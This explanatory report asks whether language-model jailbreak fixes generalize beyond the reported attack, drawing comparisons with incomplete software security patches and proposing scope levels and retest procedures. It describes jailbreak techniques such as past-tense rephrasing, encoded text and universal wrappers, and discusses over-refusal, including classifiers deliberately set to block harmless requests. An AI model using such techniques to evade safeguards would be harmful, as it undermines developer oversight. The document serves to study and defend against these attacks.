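# Do safety fixes for language models generalize beyond the reported exploit?

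## Reported jailbreaks, fixes and the range of attacks a fix can cover

A jailbreak is an input written to make a language model give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text, and some of what they learn would help a person write malware or build a weapon. Developers add safeguards so that the model declines requests for such help. People who want the answers anyway and researchers testing the safeguards both look for wordings that get around them. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the typical jailbreak as a forbidden request wrapped in additional text. The model answers this version even though it refuses the request on its own.

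A fix here means any change a developer makes to a model's weights, the filters around it or its instructions in response to a reported jailbreak. The reported input usually stops working, but it is much harder for outsiders to see how the fix affects inputs that nobody reported. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, wrote that testing had revealed a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks and that it had "effective remediations available for all of these". That statement would be true whether the company had blocked a handful of prompts or removed the weaknesses that made them work. Removing the weaknesses would do far more to hinder later attacks.

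### How a model comes to refuse

The *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It covers both model-level and system-level safeguards. Model-level safeguards are built into the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model replies, while system-level safeguards are the ones the developer builds around the model.

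Refusal training changes the model's weights. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) lists the usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. Adversarial training adds known attacks to the training data. No developer can write down every wording of every harmful request, so all of these methods depend on the model generalizing from a few examples of each harmful behavior. It often does, but nobody specifies in advance how far the refusals will extend. CNAS considers some gaps unavoidable because training only approximates the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers, and better data improves the approximation without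 making it exact.

A safety classifier is a separate, smaller model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Some classifiers also read the main model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. Anthropic trains one kind of classifier on synthetic examples, which it generates from written rules about what to allow and what to block. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with synthesizing certain chemical weapons agents. Classifiers are attractive for quick fixes because a developer can retrain and replace one without changing the main model. However, they protect a model only where they run, and anyone who downloads a model with openly published weights can leave the classifier out. For that reason, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduces a safety ranking of models,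 evaluates open-weight models without classifiers and proprietary models through their developers' own services.

Developers can also put instructions in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the user's first message. Meta's system prompt for Llama 2 encouraged refusals, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion used it when they tested a later Llama model. Changing an instruction takes minutes and requires no training, but the instruction helps only to the extent that the model follows it.

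These layers make a fix harder to judge. Suppose a developer responds to a report by adding a new classifier without changing the model's weights. The reported prompt now fails, but the model would still answer it if the classifier were removed. A variant, meaning an attack that differs from the reported one but exploits the same weakness, can therefore still exploit that weakness if the classifier misses it. A tester who sees only the blocked reply may not be able to tell which layer produced it.

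### From report to release

A fix begins with a disclosure, and the process for disclosing jailbreaks is unsettled. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that among the leading developers only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report a jailbreak. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty program and accepts them through occasional private campaigns for particular harms. Participants in such programs generally sign non-disclosure agreements, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms from Anthropic that cover even resolved jailbreaks. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks requires no such agreement and allows publication once the reporter and the company have coordinated the timing. Where the agreements apply, the reporter, who is best placed to check a fix, may not be free to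 publish the result.

The developer next tries to reproduce the attack. In its 2024 announcement *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, Anthropic asks reporters for enough detail to do this. Attacks on models are harder to reproduce than most software bugs because models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed on one try and fail on the next. OpenAI accepts reports of prompt injection, an attack in which text from a third party hijacks a user's AI agent, only if the behavior occurs at least half the time. Randomness also makes a fix harder to verify. If a prompt succeeds on 10% of attempts, ten attempts in a row will all fail about 35% of the time even without a fix.

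After reproducing the attack and grading its severity, the developer decides what the fix should cover. Staff make this decision before building the fix, when they describe the behavior they want to stop and collect training examples of it. If the examples are all rewordings of the reported prompt, staff have chosen a narrow target, even if nobody wrote that down. CNAS describes a range of responses, from patching the single jailbreak to correcting the safeguards as a system to restricting who may use the model.

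Software security offers an unusually explicit example of this choice. In its bounty policy for Claude Code, a programming tool, Anthropic told researchers that it was working on "a more holistic fix" for a group of bugs that let commands bypass the tool's permission prompt. New reports of such bugs would probably count as duplicates if the planned fix would cover them. The company had decided that many reports shared a root cause, the underlying fault that makes an exploit possible, and that it should not patch them one at a time. These were software bugs, not jailbreaks, but the same reasoning applies to both.

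Google has argued that disclosure programs are poorly suited to jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, saying that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

After building the fix, the developer chooses which attacks to try in a retest, which is a second decision about scope, and then releases the fix. CNAS proposes that US government agencies reproduce each reported attack "and its variants" themselves. Outsiders can rarely follow a case through all of these steps. The bypass of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is a partial exception, because the company published an account of both the report and the fix. Developers usually make these decisions alone. Gleave's organization, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release, and in its experience they listen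 but dispute how severe the findings are, set their own timelines for updates and don't guarantee that they will act on a finding.

### Five scope levels

"The fix works" can mean several things, depending on how far a tester went beyond the original report. The five levels below put those meanings in an order created for this reference, which is not an industry standard. Later sections use the levels to compare studies that tested different things. The example throughout is Andriushchenko and Flammarion's published attack, which rephrases a harmful request as a question about the past.

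1. **The reported prompt, sampled again.** The tester sends the exact input from the report many times. In the example, this is one past-tense question about one harmful subject. Passing shows that the developer has dealt with the report itself.
2. **The same technique with other harmful requests.** The tester keeps the past-tense phrasing and changes the subject.
3. **An altered form of the technique.** The tester changes the method while keeping its basic idea, for instance by moving from the past tense to the future.
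4. **Other techniques that exploit the same weakness.** If the past tense works because refusal training covered too few ways of phrasing a request, then other unfamiliar ways of presenting one, such as encoded text, belong here.
5. **Any technique that reaches the same harm.** The tester may use anything, including methods with no connection to phrasing, such as strings of characters found by automated search.

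Levels 2 and 3 stay within an attack family, meaning all the attacks that one named technique produces. Level 4 covers the attack class, meaning every attack that exploits the same weakness, whatever its technique. When a developer says it has fixed a type of jailbreak, a reader should ask whether it means the family or the class.

Level 4 is the hardest to define. Engineers can often find the faulty code behind an ordinary software bug and work out what else it affects. Nobody can yet do this routinely for a failed refusal, so "the same weakness" is usually a hypothesis, and two careful testers could place the same attack at different levels. For example, the past-tense attack might work because the training examples lacked variety, or because the model treats historical questions as harmless. In the second case, encoded text exploits a different weakness and belongs at level 5.

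A fix that passes at one level can also fail at a lower one. Level 2 tests the reported technique on different harmful requests, while level 5 tests any technique that could produce the same harm. For example, an output classifier for biological weapons could stop every known route to that harm, a strong result at level 5, but fail at level 2 because the reported technique still works for requests about malware.

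### Breadth of a jailbreak and breadth of a fix

Public discussions mostly call a jailbreak "broad" or "narrow" according to how many harmful tasks it unlocks. CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if adding the same text to many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields, draws out forbidden answers. Anthropic's 2024 bounty counted a jailbreak as universal if it got the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for consistently getting accurate harmful information, as opposed to getting a model to say something toxic once.

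Severity scales also measure this quantity. Anthropic's draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks has four axes, including "breadth of capability gain", the number of distinct targets, tasks or attack types on which the same technique works. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system in November 2026 that also takes scope into account. The system is modeled on CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities.

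The breadth of a fix is the number of different jailbreaks that one change stops. It is easy to confuse with the breadth of a jailbreak, but neither is a good guide to the other. For example, a block of text that unlocks answers on every subject when a user pastes it in front of a request is a very broad jailbreak. A developer could stop it with a filter that matches that exact text, but this fix would be very narrow, since a reworded version would get past the filter. Another jailbreak might unlock only one minor behavior. If the developer responds by retraining a classifier to recognize that behavior however the user asks for it, the fix might stop dozens of techniques that nobody has reported yet.

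So a developer who says "we fixed a universal jailbreak" has described how serious the problem was, but not how broad the fix is. A high severity score does justify a more demanding test, because a technique that works on many tasks gives testers more to check at level 2.

### Measuring success without rewarding refusal

Researchers usually report the strength of an attack as its attack success rate, and compare the rate before and after a fix. The term covers at least two measurements. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, reports each model's "chance of a break within one attempt" on its weapons benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead count the harmful requests that get at least one unsafe reply in up to 20 attempts.

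The success rate over several attempts can be much higher than the rate for a single attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, which is about 64% when $p$ is 5% and $k$ is 20. Real attempts are less independent, because some requests are much easier to unlock than others. If 5% of requests succeed every time and the rest never do, both rates are 5%. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires knowing how the successes are distributed across requests.

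The judge that decides which replies count as harmful is often another language model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion scored replies with two models and a rule-based check so that their results would not depend on the quirks of one judge. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on success rates that are not comparable. A test of a fix should at least use the same requests, number of attempts and judge before and after the fix.

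Even a well-measured drop to zero proves little by itself, because a fix that blocked every input would reach zero at all five scope levels and make the model useless. The drop doesn't measure over-refusal, which is the refusing or blocking of harmless requests. Artificial Analysis notes that a model that refused everything would come first in its ranking if only refusals counted. Its score therefore combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight.

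The choice of harmless requests also matters. After almost any fix, a model will still answer questions about recipes and holiday plans, so a test built on those would miss most of the over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion used 100 borderline requests that matched the harmful ones in topic but were acceptable to answer. In some fields, even experts find the border hard to draw. Anthropic notes that scientists researching a treatment sometimes have to produce the compounds that cause the disease. Some over-refusal is also deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests it knows are probably harmless, as a safety margin against harmful ones.

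Over-refusal can also make a fix appear broader. A classifier that blocks everything on a topic will stop variants its developer never considered, which is enough to make it look excellent at level 4 or 5. If a study reports a falling attack success rate but no over-refusal figure, readers can't tell whether the model has become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or is refusing more of both.

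## Incomplete patches and variant hunting in software security

Software developers have dealt with incomplete fixes for decades, and researchers have measured how often they occur. A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker do something a program should prevent, such as reading private data or running the attacker's own code. Developers remove vulnerabilities by changing the program's code, and these changes are called patches. Vulnerability reports usually include a proof of concept, a small program or input that triggers the flaw. Developers can check a patch by running the proof of concept again, but this tests only one way of reaching the flaw.

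Maddie Stone, who studied attacks for Google's security research team Project Zero, sets a higher standard in *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*. She calls a patch complete if it is both correct and comprehensive. A correct patch ends all exploitation of the vulnerability, and a comprehensive one applies the fix everywhere the flaw occurs, so that it also covers the variants. She wrote that many vendors fall short of this standard by blocking only the path that the proof of concept takes. Of the five scope levels, level 4 comes closest to her standard because it tests whether any technique can still exploit the same weakness.

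### Variants among exploited flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available. Stone examined the 24 zero-days that defenders detected in 2020 and found that six were closely related to vulnerabilities already public. For some of the six, attackers only had to change a line or two of an earlier exploit.

Stone also listed three exploited flaws that vendors had failed to fix properly. Dark Reading's *Patch Imperfect* (2021), a trade-press report on a talk she gave, added all three to the six variants and put the combined share at more than a third. But two of the three were already among the six variants, so the correct share is at most seven of 24.

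One of the patches in Stone's review failed even at level 1. In 2019 Microsoft patched a flaw in Internet Explorer's old scripting engine, but the original proof of concept still worked. Attackers exploited four flaws in that engine between 2018 and 2020, all involving variables that the engine's memory manager failed to track. Google attributed all four exploits to the same attacker.

Another patch changed how attackers could exploit a flaw without removing it. A Windows printing component let a program with few privileges choose the memory addresses that a more privileged program used when copying data. Microsoft's first patch replaced the addresses with offsets (positions relative to a starting point), but an attacker could misuse those too. Seven months later, a second patch made the component check that every copy stayed within the memory reserved for the message.

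The share of variants was higher in 2022. Stone (2022) classed at least nine of the 18 zero-days from the first half of that year as variants of vulnerabilities that vendors had already patched. For the full year, Stone (2023), in *The ups and downs of 0-days*, counted 17 variants among 41 zero-days. More than 20% of the year's zero-days were variants of flaws that attackers had already used as zero-days in 2020 or 2021, so the discovery of an attack had often not led to a complete fix for the flaw it used.

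Google still counts zero-days but has published less about how they relate to earlier flaws. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, report 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. They do not say what share were variants, and Stone's figures end in 2022.

These percentages are shares of attacks, not the share of patches that failed. Suppose vendors issue 1,000 patches and ten are incomplete. If attackers use ten zero-days that year and four exploit incomplete patches, 40% of the attacks involve a failed patch, although only 1% of the patches failed. The share of attacks could also rise without any change in patch quality if attackers learned that variants are easy to find.

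"Variant" is also a broader category than "failed patch". One of the six cases from 2020 was a flaw in Apple's font code that resembled one reported years earlier in Microsoft's separate copy of the same code. Stone doubted that anyone would have expected Apple to act on the Microsoft report. The nine cases from early 2022 include two flaws that vendors had fixed and later reintroduced. All of the counts exclude undetected attacks.

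### How often patches are incomplete

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches* (Li and Paxson, 2017) provides a basis for estimating how often patches fail. It covers more than 4,000 patches for 3,094 vulnerabilities in open-source software, whose code and change history are public. The vulnerabilities come from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog that identifies each one by a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number.

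Li and Paxson looked for vulnerabilities that developers had patched more than once. They excluded those whose patches all arrived within 24 hours, assuming the developers had split a single fix into pieces. They then examined a random 50 of the remaining 440 by hand and found that the first patch had not fully fixed the vulnerability in 26 of them. Applying that proportion to all 440 gives about 229 incomplete fixes, or 7% of the 3,094 vulnerabilities in the dataset. Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 5% to 9%.

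They also estimated that about 5% of fixes were "regressive", meaning that the patch introduced a new error. (Elsewhere in this report, a regression is the return of an old weakness.) The median time to correct an incomplete fix was 181.5 days, compared with 33 days for a regressive one. One likely reason is that a new error disrupts ordinary users, who complain, while a remaining security hole may affect nobody until an attacker finds it.

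Woo, Choi and Lee (2025), in *A large-scale analysis of the effectiveness of publicly reported security patches*, automatically searched 8,100 patches for unreliable ones. Their program flagged a patch if a later change reworked the same lines in the same function, which was true of 476 patches, or 5.9%. Some of the later changes only tidied the code or fixed compilation errors. 239 patches, or 3.0% of the total, needed further work for security reasons, judging by the developers' descriptions.

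The largest of these studies found the lowest rate of incomplete patches. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) started from 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches, found 1,646 for which the database listed several patches, and read them all by hand. About half had several patches only because the developers had applied the same fix to several versions or projects. In 641 cases, or 2.6% of all the vulnerabilities, the first patch was incomplete, and in 119 it introduced a bug.

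| Study | Denominator | What counts as incomplete | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Paxson | 3,094 vulnerabilities | A later patch had to finish the fix, and the project's history links the two | About 7% (estimate from a sample) |
| Woo and colleagues | 8,100 patches | A later change reworked the same lines, for any reason | 5.9% |
| Woo and colleagues | 8,100 patches | The same, with a security reason in the description | 3.0% |
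| Qi and colleagues | 25,113 vulnerabilities | The database lists a later patch that finished the fix | 2.6% |

Much of the spread probably arises because the researchers looked for patches in different places. Qi and colleagues relied on the database's patch lists, which are often out of date. Li and Paxson found several patches for 11.5% of vulnerabilities when they used the database alone, and for 22.0% after they searched the projects' histories. Woo and colleagues found that public databases mentioned only 86 of the 557 follow-up patches they identified.

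The paper's own method misses cases too. It is based on known pairs of incomplete and follow-up patches, only 72% of which fit the pattern the program looks for. The count also excludes the known pairs.

A larger problem is that all three studies count a patch as incomplete only if somebody noticed the gap and wrote another patch, so an incomplete patch that nobody has looked at since counts as a success. The figures for incomplete patches are therefore minimums, and they don't show that 93% or 97% of patches are complete.

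Reliability also varies with the type of flaw. Woo and colleagues' collection included 1,034 patches for cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker plant code in a web page that other people will open, and only five of them were unreliable. Flaws that let a program read outside the memory reserved for some data accounted for 136 of the 476 unreliable patches. The researchers attribute the difference to a well-known remedy for cross-site scripting, which is to convert special characters so that the browser displays them instead of running them. Memory errors have no single remedy of this kind and often take several attempts to fix.

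### Why developers miss variants

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, collected 26 incomplete fixes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to study their causes. Because they searched only for incomplete fixes, their collection can't show how common these are. They attribute a 12% rate to Li and Paxson in their introduction, but that figure appears to add the 7% of fixes that were incomplete to the 5% that introduced new errors.

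They traced the 26 failures to three causes. Some developers treated a symptom. In 2017, one responded to a crash by removing the check that had triggered it, which caused a new memory error. Others understood the fault but overlooked similar code elsewhere, as when a 2016 patch fixed several of the kernel's file systems but missed one called tmpfs. The rest understood the fault but made a mistake in the repair. One cleared the wrong one of two variables with nearly identical names, and the leak stayed open for more than four years.

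The first two causes have close counterparts in work on jailbreaks. Training a model to refuse the reported wording treats a symptom. A developer may also correctly conclude that the model mishandles unfamiliar phrasings but overlook similar cases by collecting training examples of only one such phrasing.

Time pressure contributes too. Qi and colleagues note that a vulnerability report often identifies only one attack path, and that vendors patch that path before later analysis reveals others. In urgent cases, vendors may deliberately release a workaround before the full fix, as they did in 16 of the 1,646 cases. This is sensible as long as everyone knows the workaround is temporary.

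### Patches written by language models

Developers increasingly ask language models to write patches, and several groups have tested these patches. The groups examine each patch themselves, so the failure rates they report don't depend on someone happening to notice a problem later.

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports the largest of these tests. The password manager company had one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic write 6,480 patches for six recently disclosed vulnerabilities. It excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to have looked up the official patch. Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the vulnerability without causing other problems. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for instance by rejecting valid inputs along with malicious ones. The other 53.9% left the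 vulnerability open, introduced a new one or did both.

1Password chose hard cases, vulnerabilities whose complete fixes required changes in several places, and some of its prompts gave the models wrong information about the cause or the fix. The success rate was 15% with those prompts and 31% with accurate ones. The company later acknowledged that its cost limits and default settings may have held the models back. The thousands of patches covered only six vulnerabilities, and success varied widely among them, so the average is less precise than the number of patches suggests. These results don't support a comparison with the human rates above, which cover all kinds of flaws, including many easy ones.

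In more than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability, the model blocked the path to the dangerous code but left that code in place. One of the six vulnerabilities was in Spring AI, a programming toolkit that passed user input to a component able to run it as code. Both models often altered selected characters in the input so that malicious text would not reach the component in a usable form. According to 1Password, a proper fix would have replaced the component with a restricted version. The models' patches could stop the proof of concept, but another malicious input might still reach the component.

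*ContraFix* (2026), which describes an AI system for repairing vulnerabilities, contains similar examples. A manual check found 77 incorrect patches among those that had passed a standard benchmark. Of these, 44 were incomplete or specific to the proof of concept, and 33 broke legitimate behavior. In one incomplete patch, the system protected the function that the proof of concept used but not several related functions that depended on the same assumption about the data.

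### CVE-2022-22620, a complete fix that did not last

Even a complete patch can be undone later. Stone (2022) reconstructed the history of CVE-2022-22620, a flaw in WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari browser. WebKit counts how many parts of its code are using an object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. Some of the code that handled browsing history used an object without adding to the count. WebKit could therefore free the object while that code still needed it, and the code would keep using that memory even though it might by then hold something else.

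Sergei Glazunov, a security researcher, reported the flaw in 2013. The developers' response was unusually thorough. They changed every function that passed the object to the faulty code so that each one registered its use, which also closed a second route to the flaw that the report had not mentioned. They also wrote an explanation of the flaw, added a test based on the report and made the surrounding code harder to attack.

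In October 2016, while working on WebKit's error handling, a developer also changed the history code so that it handed out the object without registering a use. A second change, in December, brought the flaw back by removing the registration from the route that the 2013 report had not mentioned. The reason given in its note was that no other code was passing on ownership of the object, which was true by then because of the October change. The October change affected 40 files and the December change 95, and each added or deleted more than 2,000 lines. Stone thought it unrealistic to expect reviewers to work out how every line of such a change affected security.

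The flaw remained for five years. Apple patched it again in January 2022, after attackers had exploited it.

The 2013 test should have caught this, but it kept passing. When Stone ran it on the vulnerable version of WebKit, nothing crashed. The developers had fixed the flaw on every route, but their test used only the route in the original report, which the extra protection from 2013 still covered.

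A regression test can therefore be much narrower than the fix it is meant to protect. If the developers had written a test for each route they closed, one of those tests would probably have failed in December 2016. An AI company takes the same risk when it keeps only the reported prompt as a test for later versions of its model.

### How variant hunting works

Variant hunting is the search for flaws similar to a reported one. Stone's review of early 2022 describes the analyses involved. Combined with regression testing, these analyses form a procedure that a developer can follow after any report.

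**To find the root cause**, the developer works out which fault the proof of concept exploits and, if possible, how it got into the code. The finding should be specific enough to show where else the fault might appear. For example, knowing that "this code uses the history object without registering its use" lets the developer check every other function that handles the object, while knowing only that "Safari crashes on this page" doesn't help locate similar faults.

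To find the same fault elsewhere, developers read the rest of the affected component and search the code for the same pattern. Many also use fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of generated inputs to try to make it crash. If a fuzzer missed the reported flaw, finding out why can reveal other flaws it missed for the same reason.

Liu and colleagues automated part of this search for the Linux kernel. They used a tool to extract the pattern of changes from each of the patches for 1,615 vulnerabilities. When developers had made the same change in many similar components, the researchers checked by hand whether the developers had missed any. They found two incomplete fixes. In one case, developers had applied a 2017 fix to the code for a dozen types of processor, but the code added in 2018 to support another type reused older code without the fix. The original patch had covered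 everything that existed at the time, so only a later search could have found the gap.

The method found only two cases from 1,615 vulnerabilities, and it can detect only one of the three causes of failure. It works because similar faults often appear in similar-looking code.

The reviewer checks whether the patch removes the underlying fault, because rerunning the proof of concept can't show this. Stone encourages vendors to show their planned fix to the person who reported the flaw, who can then look for gaps before release. In Woo and colleagues' data, someone other than the original author wrote 54% of the follow-up patches, which suggests that outside review matters in practice.

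Qi and colleagues tested whether software could do this check automatically. They trained seven models, including small language models for code, to recognize vulnerable code, then tested them on code from before and after the final patch in cases where an earlier fix was incomplete. None reached 50% accuracy, while labeling every sample as vulnerable would have scored 57%. The models often gave the same label to the original, partly fixed and fully fixed code, since these versions differ by only a few lines. The researchers excluded large language models because their training data might have contained the answers, so the result is weak evidence about what current systems can do.

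Running the patched program is a more promising approach than classifying its code. *P2Patch* (2026) describes a system in which AI writes a patch and then searches for new ways to trigger the same vulnerability in the patched program. The system counts a bypass only if running the program confirms it. In 41% of runs, the system found a way around one of its own patches that had blocked the original proof of the vulnerability, so a developer who tested only against that proof would have accepted the patch.

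Much of the difference between 41% and the single-digit rates for human patches may come from how incomplete patches were found. The *P2Patch* system attacked its own patches right away, while the studies of human patches relied on someone coming across a problem. The patch writers and the vulnerabilities also differ, so the gap doesn't measure how many incomplete human patches remain undiscovered, though it is a reason to suspect that there are many.

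Anthropic took a similar position in comments that 1Password published with its results. It said that AI now generates patches faster than anyone can verify them, and that verification should rely on running the code, with human experts as the final reviewers.

The developer keeps the proof of concept and every variant found as regression tests, and runs them after each later change. *ContraFix* adds that the tests should include valid inputs close to the malicious ones, so that a patch can't pass by rejecting both. Stone judged that better patching and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in early 2022.

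Stone also recommends studying how attackers turn a flaw into a working attack. The attacker behind the four Internet Explorer exploits used the same method each time and only had to supply a new flaw. If Microsoft had blocked the method, exploiting each new flaw would have taken much more work. For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent to blocking the method is a safeguard at scope level 5, which tries to stop a harmful result however the user reaches it.

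### How far the comparison with jailbreaks holds

The procedure depends on locating the fault. Stone traced the WebKit flaw to particular functions and to the month it returned. A language model's tendency to answer a disguised request is spread over its weights, and retraining changes many of them slightly. Comparing the weights before and after a fix does not show which requests the model will now refuse. Researchers therefore cannot search the weights for similar faults as Liu and colleagues searched the kernel, and they have to test by experiment whether a patch addresses the cause.

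Reading code can also settle questions about inputs that nobody has tried. One of the zero-days of 2020 was in FreeType, a library that displays fonts. In 2014 its developers had added a size limit for images embedded in fonts, but the program applied the limit only after shortening the numbers that gave the image's width and height, so a very large image could appear small enough to pass. The 2020 patch moved the check before the shortening. A reader of the new code can see that it rejects every image over the limit, without testing them one by one. Harmful requests have no measurable property like width that a developer could check. A test on a thousand disguised requests yields a success rate for requests like those, which may not apply to a new kind of disguise.

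Software developers also tend to have a clearer idea of what counts as a failure. A program should never read memory outside the area reserved for it, whoever supplied the input, whereas whether a model should help with a request can depend on who is asking. In explaining its cybersecurity safeguards for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notes that security professionals use break-in techniques in their daily work, and that legitimate use differs from an attack in who is doing the work and with what authorization. A model usually can't verify either. So a developer who understands a jailbreak perfectly might still not know exactly which requests the model should refuse.

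Perhaps the most important difference is that a jailbreak may depend on something the developer wants to keep, such as the model's ability to understand an unusual phrasing or read encoded text. In the Spring AI case, the developers could replace the dangerous component and keep the product. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this difficulty by allowing assessors to raise a jailbreak's rating if it "exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch". Blocking paths to the cause, which software engineers rightly consider inferior to removing it, may be the best fix available for some jailbreaks. In those cases, it makes sense to judge the fix by how many paths it blocks.

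One advantage of closed models is that attackers cannot read the fixes. Attackers, like reviewers, can read an open-source patch and use it to work out the flaw. Li and Paxson found that in over half of cases, developers had published the patch more than a week before the vulnerability was announced, which gives attackers time to target users who have not yet updated. When a company retrains a model or changes a classifier on its own servers, it publishes no patch, and every user gets the new version at once. The drawback is that independent testers, like attackers, have to find out what changed by testing the model.

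The failure rates for software patches can't be applied to jailbreak fixes, because they all depend on someone being able to tell afterwards that two flaws were the same. On rates, the comparison suggests at most that complete fixes are more common where developers have a standard remedy for the whole type of flaw, as they do for cross-site scripting but not for jailbreaks.

Several software security practices also work for language models because they don't require reading the fix. Independent retesting helps with both retrained models and patched browsers, since a person who did not build the fix is more likely to try something its author never considered. Regression tests also work if they cover the variants the fix was supposed to stop and include harmless requests similar to the harmful ones. Each test has to run many times on a model, because a single refusal may be due to chance.

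Finding the root cause before building the fix is still worthwhile, but the developer has to test their hypothesis about the cause. Suppose the developer blames the past-tense jailbreak on too little variety in the training examples. Other unusual phrasings should then also get past the old model but fail against the new one, even if the developer held them out of the training data. If they still work on the new model, the developer has either misunderstood the weakness or fixed only part of it. Writing the hypothesis down before the retest makes it harder to explain such a result away.

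## How to test a fix on attacks it was not built from

A retest needs a definition of success that covers both what the fix should change and what it should leave alone. Researchers in model editing, who make small changes to a trained model without retraining it from scratch, already define success this way. After a typical edit, which replaces one fact, the model should give the new answer however a user words the question, and its other answers should stay the same.

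In *Editing Large Language Models*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023) judge an edit by three criteria. Reliability is the share of edited cases for which the model gives the intended answer. Generalization is the same share for closely related inputs, usually rewordings. Locality is the share of unrelated inputs for which the edit leaves the model's answer unchanged.

A jailbreak fix has to be tested for reliability, generality and locality. Reliability means passing at scope level 1, where the tester sends only the reported prompt. Generality means passing at the higher levels, and locality means leaving harmless requests alone. When Yao and colleagues applied one simple editing method to the model GPT-J, it scored 99.9% for reliability, 97.5% for generality and 1.0% for locality. The edits worked on almost every rewording, but they also changed almost every unrelated answer. A jailbreak fix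 with the same scores would block attacks by refusing nearly everything. This was an extreme case, but *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) also shows a trade-off between generality and locality across several editing methods.

A generality score also depends on how much the test inputs differ from the original input. Yao and colleagues found that the usual rewordings often changed only a few words. Several methods scored above 90% on them, but no method scored above 59% on questions that required one step of reasoning from the edited fact.

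*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2024) applied similar criteria to safety fixes. Its benchmark, SafeEdit, combines 540 harmful questions with 48 attack prompts, which are texts a user adds to a question to get it past the model's safeguards. The researchers built each fix from one attack, an unsafe reply and a safe reply. They then tested the fix on the same attack prompt with other questions (level 2) and on other attack prompts with the same question. The attack prompts came from websites, several papers and the team's own writing, so the second test probably mixes levels 3 to 5.

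On Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta, simple fine-tuning raised the share of safe replies from 47% to 97% on new questions with the same attack prompt, but only from 22% to 47% on other attack prompts. The team's own method, which also adds an instruction to every query, matched the 97% on new questions and reached 77% on other attack prompts. Testing only up to level 2, with new questions but the same attack prompt, would have made the two fixes look equally good.

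Wang and colleagues checked their method for side effects on fluency, factual questions and summaries. With the method applied, the model scored about two percentage points lower on factual questions. None of these checks would show whether the model had started refusing borderline requests, so some of the improvement to 77% could come from over-refusal.

### The test procedure

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) argues that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable scoring sometimes make it impossible to compare defenses fairly. In the following procedure, the tester makes most choices before anyone sees a result. The procedure uses only published attacks and requests, so the tester doesn't have to invent new variants.

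1. State the intended scope level. The developer writes down which level the fix should reach, for which harms, and how low the success rate should be. Otherwise, a developer whose fix fails on variants can say afterwards that it was only meant for the reported technique.

2. Freeze the fix. The tester records the versions of the weights, classifiers and instructions, along with settings such as temperature, which controls how random the replies are. If the developer adjusts the fix after seeing which cases fail, those cases have become training material and the final test needs new ones. SafeEdit allows for this by providing 4,050 cases for training, 2,700 for validation and 1,350 for testing. Outsiders often can't freeze a commercial model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of automated judges, excluded such models partly because companies update or withdraw them without notice.

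3. Run the same published test sets before and after the fix. HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, has 400 harmful requests in its test set. StrongREJECT, another benchmark, applies 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests. The attacks must work against the old version, because an attack that always failed can't show that the fix helped. The requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from one published set and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case.

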